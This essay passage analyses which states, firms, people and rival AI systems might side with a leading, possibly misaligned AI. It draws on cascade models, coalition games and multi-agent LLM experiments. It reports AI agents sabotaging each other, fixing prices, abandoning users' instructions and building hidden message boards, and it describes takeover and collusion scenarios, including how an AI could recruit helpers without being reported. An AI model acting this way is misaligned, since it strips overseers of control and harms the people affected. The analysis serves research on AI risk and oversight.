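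Suppose ten actors are deciding whether to side with an AI leader. The first will join even if nobody else does, the second once one other has joined, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first joins, the second follows, then the third, and eventually all ten have joined. But if the group is identical except that the second actor waits for two others instead of one, only the first joins, because nobody else will follow a single actor.

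In general, if r(t) is the share of actors who have joined by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r. In the changed group, 10% have joined after the first round and only 10% have a threshold of 10% or lower, so no one else joins.

| Thresholds of the ten actors | Number who join |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
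| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 10 |

The last two rows show that one reluctant actor matters much less if the others are eager. But when each actor will join only after the one before it, a leader stuck with one follower could win all ten by bribing a single actor to join early. Its opponents could stop the rest from joining just as easily by offering that same actor protection. Granovetter warns against inferring people's preferences from the outcome, and this applies to AI too. If only one country sided with a leader, the other nine might still be close to joining.

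States also differ in power, so some of their decisions matter more than others. In the running example, if two followers joined the leader, their combined power would exceed Fiammenghi's absolute security threshold, where resistance becomes hopeless. The other four rivals might then join too, even if they had planned to wait until more had done so.

The simple model leaves out two things that would slow such a cascade. Followers can later leave, as many of Napoleon's did, and those who join for profit may not want others to join. If the leader has 60 units to hand out, three followers get 20 each but ten get only 6 each, so a follower seeking profit does best to join early and discourage others.

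### States

A state might side with an AI leader to get its technology, to be protected from someone else, or to share in its gains. Protection has been a strong motive in the past. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues from European cases between 1683 and 1913 that a great power facing a potential hegemon must also consider its neighbours. Resisting the potential hegemon uses up forces that the state needs at home, and the neighbours may ally with the potential hegemon. Siding with it protects the state from those neighbours but makes hegemony more likely. Frendem expects a state to side with the potential hegemon when the state's neighbours are dangerous and its support is unlikely to lead to a bid for hegemony, and to combine support with resistance when both risks are high. Japan, with China next door, might therefore accept a large American lead in AI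 that Brazil would resent.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a strategy that relies partly on other countries wanting the leader's technology. As quoted by Mateusz, he calls for an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries if they supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Its worst adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better to accept the same deal than to fight a superior enemy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei again argues for a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, but adds that democracies need firm limits on using AI against their own people.

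The plan works like Granovetter's chain, since each new member leaves the rest with more to lose by staying outside. Mateusz doubts that the coalition's lead over China would be large enough or last long enough. China has released models close to the American ones, and it may eventually stop needing foreign chips. If it could offer other countries nearly the same benefits without political conditions, many would have little reason to accept Amodei's terms.

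Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. That precedent is mixed. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor that started up in 1967, and Iran still had it after the 1979 revolution made the country an enemy. With AI, the coalition would have more control over its members if it ran the models in its own data centres and could cut off a disloyal member within minutes. It would not have that control over countries that could download a model almost as good.

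The physicist Max Tegmark makes a more basic objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks people are closer to building AI that matches them at nearly all mental work than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, a race to build it would have no human winner, however large the coalition, and the countries that joined would have helped to create the AI that overpowered them.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows states using American AI. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in 2025, promotes "full-stack" packages that combine hardware, data, models and security. According to International Trade Administration material from 2026, the program aims to spread American systems around the world and deepen ties with allies. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reports that the government would also put diplomatic effort into partnerships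 like its recent technology pact with Britain. But Britain seems to be hedging. It has not promised to back American dominance, and its prime minister now wants a G20 agreement that would put developers everywhere under closer control.

The Netherlands has come closer to taking sides. Under American pressure, it has restricted exports of ASML's advanced chip-making machines to China since 2023, and it widened the controls in April 2025. The controls cost ASML sales and slow China, the main rival to the US lead in AI. Even so, the Dutch government may be balancing against China as much as siding with the United States.

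### Firms

Companies can help a leader without caring whether it dominates anyone. Suppose two rival manufacturers each earn 10. If one of them adopts the leader's AI, it earns 14 and the other's profit falls to 4. If both adopt it, competition makes them pass the savings on to customers, and each earns 9 after paying the leader. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by adopting the AI, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off, while the leader and the customers gain.

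The American export programme shows how readily firms respond to such incentives. According to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by the close of applications at the end of June. Axios reported that successful applicants would get federal loans, government investment and faster licensing. These firms wanted sales and subsidies, and their applications don't show that they would help the American government, or any AI company, try to rule other countries.

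Commercial use could, however, turn into political support. A firm that has rebuilt its business around the leader's AI would lose a lot if governments shut the leader down, so it may lobby against restrictions long before anyone talks about a takeover. It might also hesitate to obey an order to disconnect. The firm would support the leader only while it had no substitute, so a competing model of similar quality would weaken that support more than moral appeals would.

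### Individuals

Individuals matter most when they hold keys, sign orders or run data centres. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that misaligned AIs could reward human allies with valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money, and could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. They might also tell people, sincerely, that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better.

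Open recruitment would be risky. If an AI approached 20 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of agreeing and 10% chance of reporting it, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one helper and an 88% chance of being reported. It would do better to study people first and ask only those likely to agree, or to disguise its requests as ordinary work. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed in July 2026 refused its malicious code. This single case shows only that pressure from an AI can fail against a person who knows the job.

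Some people might help out of conviction. Tegmark describes a small school of thought that would welcome smarter machines replacing humanity. He lists the AI researcher Richard Sutton among its supporters and quotes him as asking, "Why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" Somebody who supports AI rule in principle might still object to a particular AI, or refuse to break the law for it.

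Attachment to a system is more common, and the best evidence comes from ChatGPT. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protesters wanted to keep talking to a chatbot, not to give it power. They still got OpenAI to reverse a decision about which model to run, and a misaligned AI would benefit from that kind of loyalty if its developer wanted to shut it down.

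Amodei sees "AI girlfriends" and cases of "AI psychosis", in which people seem to lose touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot, as early signs of what stronger systems could do. He fears that an AI that got to know people over years could persuade many of them, perhaps most, to adopt almost any ideology. Nobody has shown that an AI can influence people on that scale. A future ruler would probably need popular support less than past rulers did. Amodei points out that autocrats now depend on people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, whereas AI-run surveillance and weapons would not.

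### Whether followers could trust the leader

A leader that doesn't need people to enforce its orders may eventually not need followers at all. Walt wrote in 1985 that allying with the dominant power means relying on its "continued benevolence", as quoted in the blog post *Walt* (2008). According to Wikisum's *walt the origins of alliances*, his theory holds that members of a defensive alliance can trust each other because each is protecting itself, while a dominant state has to make a sacrifice to convince followers that it won't turn on them later. But Savic and Shirkey treat balancing as a commitment problem too, and the winners of Acemoglu and colleagues' coalition game may eliminate each other. A small state may therefore have to choose between two sides that it can't trust.

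Past leaders have often betrayed their followers. Schweller argues that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral countries. Hitler made the same mistake when he attacked the Soviet Union. A more patient leader could wait to betray its partners until it no longer needed them.

Followers may join even if they have little trust in the leader. Suppose a country expects a payoff of 20 from staying neutral. If it joins, it gets 40 if the leader keeps its promise and nothing if it doesn't, so it should join only if it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to keep its promise. If the leader pays 10 of the 40 in advance, that chance only has to be above one third. If the leader then seems so certain to win that neutrality is worth only 5, the country should take the advance and join even if it expects the leader to break the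 rest of the promise. Distrust is therefore most effective at keeping countries from joining while the outcome is still uncertain.

An AI's promises could be more credible than a human ruler's, partly because it wouldn't die or lose an election. Keeping its word might also require little sacrifice. If world output grew a thousandfold, a tenth of 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, which would be enough to make the AI's followers rich. The AI could also give a follower control over something it needed, for example by running its main data centres on that follower's territory. People might one day be able to inspect an AI's code and confirm that it was built to keep promises, which nobody can do with a human ruler. And while the AI still had others to recruit, it would have reason to treat its first followers well.

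Most of these reasons get weaker as the leader gets stronger. It could replace the data centres it had handed over, and once the last holdout had joined, it would have no other AIs left to win over. Even if keeping a promise took almost none of its resources, the leader would have to care about keeping it, or somebody would have to be able to enforce it. Inspecting an AI might show whether it cares, but current methods are far from good enough. Mythos 5's answers about harm poorly predicted its behaviour in simulations of the July incident, so a promise from a more capable model would, on its own, be weak evidence of what that model would do. A developer could also retrain or replace a model that had made a promise, and its successor might not keep it.

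A state or company would be somewhat easier to trust, at least at first. Courts can enforce a company's contracts as long as the government is stronger than the company. A state that breaks its treaties may lose allies it still needs. A misaligned AI that wanted to run the world without people would eventually need its followers least, so its long-term promises are the hardest to believe. Followers of any leader would be safer if they kept the means to leave. Rival AI systems might be able to trust a leading AI more than people can, if they share its goals or understand its code.

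### Followers who don't know whom they are helping

People who would never side with a misaligned AI could still help one that appeared to work for a company or a government. A supplier to the AIs' headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario would think it had an ordinary customer, and an allied government could think it was supporting the United States.

A government deciding whether to rely on an American promise would look at American law, elections and past conduct, but none of these would matter if the Americans had lost control of their AI. If the government was 90% sure that Washington would keep its word and 80% sure that Washington controlled the AI, it should be only 72% sure that the promise would be kept, assuming an uncontrolled AI would ignore it.

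A mistaken decision to back the AI can spread as more actors join. In Granovetter's chain of ten, nine actors join because others have, and each new follower makes the leader look safer to the next. If the first government to join never checked who controlled the AI, the other nine could back it without checking either.

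## Which side rival AI systems would take

Other AI systems could also side with a leading AI, and their choice could decide the outcome. Suppose a misaligned AI has 40 units of power, rival AI systems have 40 in total, and humans have 20. The table shows how the sides would compare.

| What the rival AIs do | Leader's side | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| All stay with the humans | 40 | 60 |
| A quarter join the leader, the rest stay | 50 | 50 |
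| Half stand aside, the rest stay | 40 | 40 |
| Half join the leader, the rest stay | 60 | 40 |
| All stand aside | 40 | 20 |
| All join the leader | 80 | 20 |

The leader draws level if a quarter of the rivals' power joins it, or if half stays out of the fight.

Rival AIs could behave in three ways:

- They could serve their operators, the companies, governments and people who run them. They would then resist the leader only if their operators wanted to.
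- They could join the leader, because they share its goals or expect a reward.
- They could bargain for themselves and help whichever side offered more.

If the rivals bargained as one actor, a small difference in strength could decide whether they joined the leader against humanity. In the coalition game of Acemoglu and colleagues, where winners can turn on each other, a leader and rivals with 40 units of strength each would unite and eliminate the humans, because neither could then eliminate the other. But if the leader had 41 units and the rivals 39, the leader could eliminate the rivals next, so they would refuse to unite with it and all three would survive.

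This section mostly concerns a leading AI that is misaligned. If the leader were instead a state or company with an obedient AI, rival AIs would matter mainly as tools of their owners, unless one of them abandoned its owner.

### The case for many AIs as a safeguard

Karnofsky has described a hopeful outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he compares it to the present world, where law-abiding people outnumber bad ones and so keep them in check. Safe AIs could also help people measure how dangerous other AIs are, and stop any whose developers refused to allow the measurement.

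But he doesn't think spreading AI among many companies and governments is enough to protect humanity. In Cold Takes, he accepts that a balance of power among owners answers many horror stories about AI, but argues that it doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, which in the example is 80 against 20.

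Karnofsky assumes in that post that the AIs would coordinate, and suggests only that they could do so by email. One commenter thought this was the weakest part of the argument, because companies would use AI to watch their own AIs, and AIs with different owners have no obvious way to trust each other. Any method that let them do so would probably help their overseers too. If they plotted by email, for example, an investigator could read the messages, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take such effective oversight for granted.

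The commenter seems right about tools that make an AI's goals easier to read, since people could use them too. But AIs that understood each other's code much better than people did could build trust in ways people couldn't follow.

Having many separate AIs also gives people little extra protection if each AI is fairly untrustworthy. Suppose four rivals have 10 units each, and each has a 20% chance of joining the leader. If they decide independently, there is an 18% chance that at least two join, which gives the leader's side at least 60 units. If they are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is only slightly higher, at 20%. If each has a 5% chance of joining, the figures are 1.4% and 5%, so independent decisions reduce the risk much more when each AI is more trustworthy.

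### How alike rival AIs are

AIs from different developers resemble each other in some ways. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cite research that found similarities in their creativity, mistakes, vulnerabilities to attack and strategic decisions. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. Developers also train models on other models' answers, which may pass on unwanted traits along with the intended skills. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that this can happen even when developers filter the data.

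*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models coordinated similarly well when their interests matched, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These tendencies also changed unpredictably from one version of a model to the next.

Training can change an AI system's behaviour on purpose or by accident. Anthropic once added training to help Claude resist hostile agents, and Claude began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

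Even AIs with very similar goals might not be allies. If two AIs each want to control the same data centres, their similar goals give them a reason to fight. Karnofsky's argument requires AIs to share a goal in the sense that each would be content for the other to succeed.

### Tests of loyalty between models

Similar AIs might cooperate without an agreement. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player who thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *s* expects 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting, so cooperating is better if *s* is above 71%. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because one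 player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Six of the nine models behaved roughly as if they accepted it. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60 and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. The models mostly gave selfish reasons for cooperating, so they were not showing loyalty to their own kind.

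Cooperation was much harder with more than two players. If five others each have an independent 80% chance of matching a player's choice, the chance that all five match is 33%. A conspiracy of many AIs could have the same problem. But some models cooperated even when the similarity score was random noise, so a leader might win over a few rivals just by claiming to be like them.

Models seem to trust other AIs slightly more than people, at least when they answer without reasoning first. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled as AIs, and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. The difference between the unlabelled and human conditions was not statistically significant. Most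 of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, which an AI would surely do before deciding whether to join another AI against humanity.

An AI agent's loyalty to its group depends partly on how it has seen the group treat outsiders. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which covers 15 models, agents copied the treatment they had seen, and those that had seen equal treatment showed almost no favouritism. Agents also didn't leave for a richer group on their own initiative, even when moving was free, but many agents running on weaker models left when the richer group invited them. An AI trying to lead others might therefore have to recruit them. Recruiting systems from other developers could be harder still, since *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate less when they know which model family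 their partners belong to.

A rival AI would also have to decide whether humans or other AIs were more likely to keep a promise. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran over 1,100 rounds of a conquest game in which players negotiated privately and could break any deal. The humans were significantly less reliable partners than the AIs. But AIs also differ from one another in reliability. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents chose how much to contribute to a common pool. Claude agents always cooperated, while Qwen agents never did. The Qwen agents made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them.

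Affonso found that the newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected when nobody could punish them. This is the most worrying result for a potential ally of an AI leader, because nobody could punish a leader that had just taken over the world.

### Truces, cartels and swarms

AIs with incompatible instructions can fight each other and then make peace. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each copy soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies shut down each other's processes, locked each other out and disguised their own software as another agent's.

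How these fights ended depended on the model. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language worked best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. If this tendency continues, stronger AIs may be better at settling their differences, which would make rivalry between them a weaker safeguard. However, the agents were copies of one model, and many of their truces included a request for a human to step in.

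Anthropic also tested whether sellers would unite against their customers by putting three to eight agents in a market, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices exactly by watching a public list when they didn't. This is closer to the danger Karnofsky describes, because the agents had competing interests and still cooperated at the expense of a third party. Fixing prices is easy, though, since each seller can see at once whether the others have kept to the deal. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all chose the same strategy, defected at the same moment and did badly.

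AI agents have also coordinated outside planned experiments. Anderson recounts that OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately set up a hidden message board while attacking the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in 2026. They called themselves a swarm, and some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it. OpenAI once deleted the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

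OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction contributed to this. Such training is likely to spread, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted. The swarm is good evidence that AIs can find ways to communicate without permission, but weaker evidence that AIs from rival developers would unite, because all its members came from one company and were seeking the answers to the same test.

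### Whether AIs loyal to people could work together

Rival AIs could stay loyal to their operators and still fail to stop the leader. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, each agent or team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

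The teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models.

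In the sepsis task, teams were less safe than single agents mainly because each agent left safety to the others. Team members tested the whole program less often, found fewer dangerous results and were less likely to fix those they found. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

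All the agents in that study had the same goal, but AIs defending humanity would belong to different companies and governments. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined a situation closer to this. It used five models and 77 scenarios in which people shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In each scenario, it compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents that each served one person.

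Teams that could communicate did worse than the single agent in all four settings, though by widely varying amounts. With the shared computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. With the queue for software changes, Opus 5 teams achieved 81% and the single agent 92%.

These results suggest how much strength an alliance of AIs could lose through poor coordination. In the opening example, humans and loyal rivals have 60 units against the leader's 40, so to match it they need to be at least two-thirds as effective as a single actor of their size. The Opus 5 teams were 47% as effective as the single agent with the computing budget, which would reduce the 60 units to 28. They were 88% as effective with the software queue, which would leave 53. Nobody knows which figure is closer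 to what would happen in a war, and the leader's copies might coordinate badly too.

As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the percentage of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Adding an agent to lead the team helped at every team size, and teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when the lead was told to put the most valuable work first. Governments could likewise choose one AI to coordinate their defence, if they could agree on one they all trusted. But Paliskara and colleagues found that a lead hardly helped when agents shared a group order or booking. Making each agent read its messages before completing the purchase worked much better.

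### What such experiments can show about loyalty

Experiments like these are most useful for finding out what AIs can do and which conditions change their behaviour. If agents can't share a computing budget today, they would probably struggle to run a secret worldwide conspiracy or to defend against one.

These experiments reveal much less about which side an AI would take in a real conflict. The agents were playing for points or finishing office work, and none faced shutdown or had a real chance of ruling the world. Most were following the researchers' instructions, so an agent that "betrayed" a partner may only have been playing the game well. As in other safety tests, a model that recognised it was being tested could also hide its real loyalties.

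### Deals between misaligned AIs

Two misaligned AIs with different goals would often do better to make a deal than to fight. Suppose they are equally strong and a war would destroy 20% of what they both want. Each can expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting, but 50% by splitting it equally. They would also share an interest in stopping people from building new AIs that could threaten them both. But it would be hard to make sure that neither breaks the deal once it becomes stronger.

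In *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, two rival AIs collude against humans. The leading American AI, Agent-5, is secretly misaligned. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, and works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. They agree to support each other, and each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrible new weapons. In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs and kills almost everyone in 2030.

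In the scenario, the AIs don't have to trust each other, because the successor replaces them gradually on both sides. If each AI had 40 units of power and one of them cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have 28 units left to fight the other side's 40 and the 12 of its own that already ran the successor.

This works only if the AIs know how to build a successor that will do what they agreed on. *AI 2027 Response* argues that they may not, because a model's values are mixed up with everything else in it and could be very hard to extract and combine. The two AIs might then prefer to fight, or to settle the matter with a gamble that eliminates one of them.

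*AI 2027* illustrates how a deal could work but is not evidence that one would happen, because the project's team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. In the same project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the rivals take different sides. A Chinese AI joins the misaligned leader, and they run their operations together so that neither can manage without the other. An American AI, Elara-3, stays loyal to humans. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they negotiate. Humans survive, but the misaligned AIs get three-quarters of the resources in space.

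People could also try to keep rival AIs on their side by offering them more. Suppose a rival values half the world at 50 and would get 10 by staying with humans, and an alliance with the leader would have a 90% chance of winning. The rival should then join the leader if it thinks the leader is more than 22% likely to share afterwards. If humans offered it 20, that threshold would rise to 44%. But the rival would have to believe the offer, and a developer that discovered its AI had been considering a rebellion would have a strong reason to retrain it.
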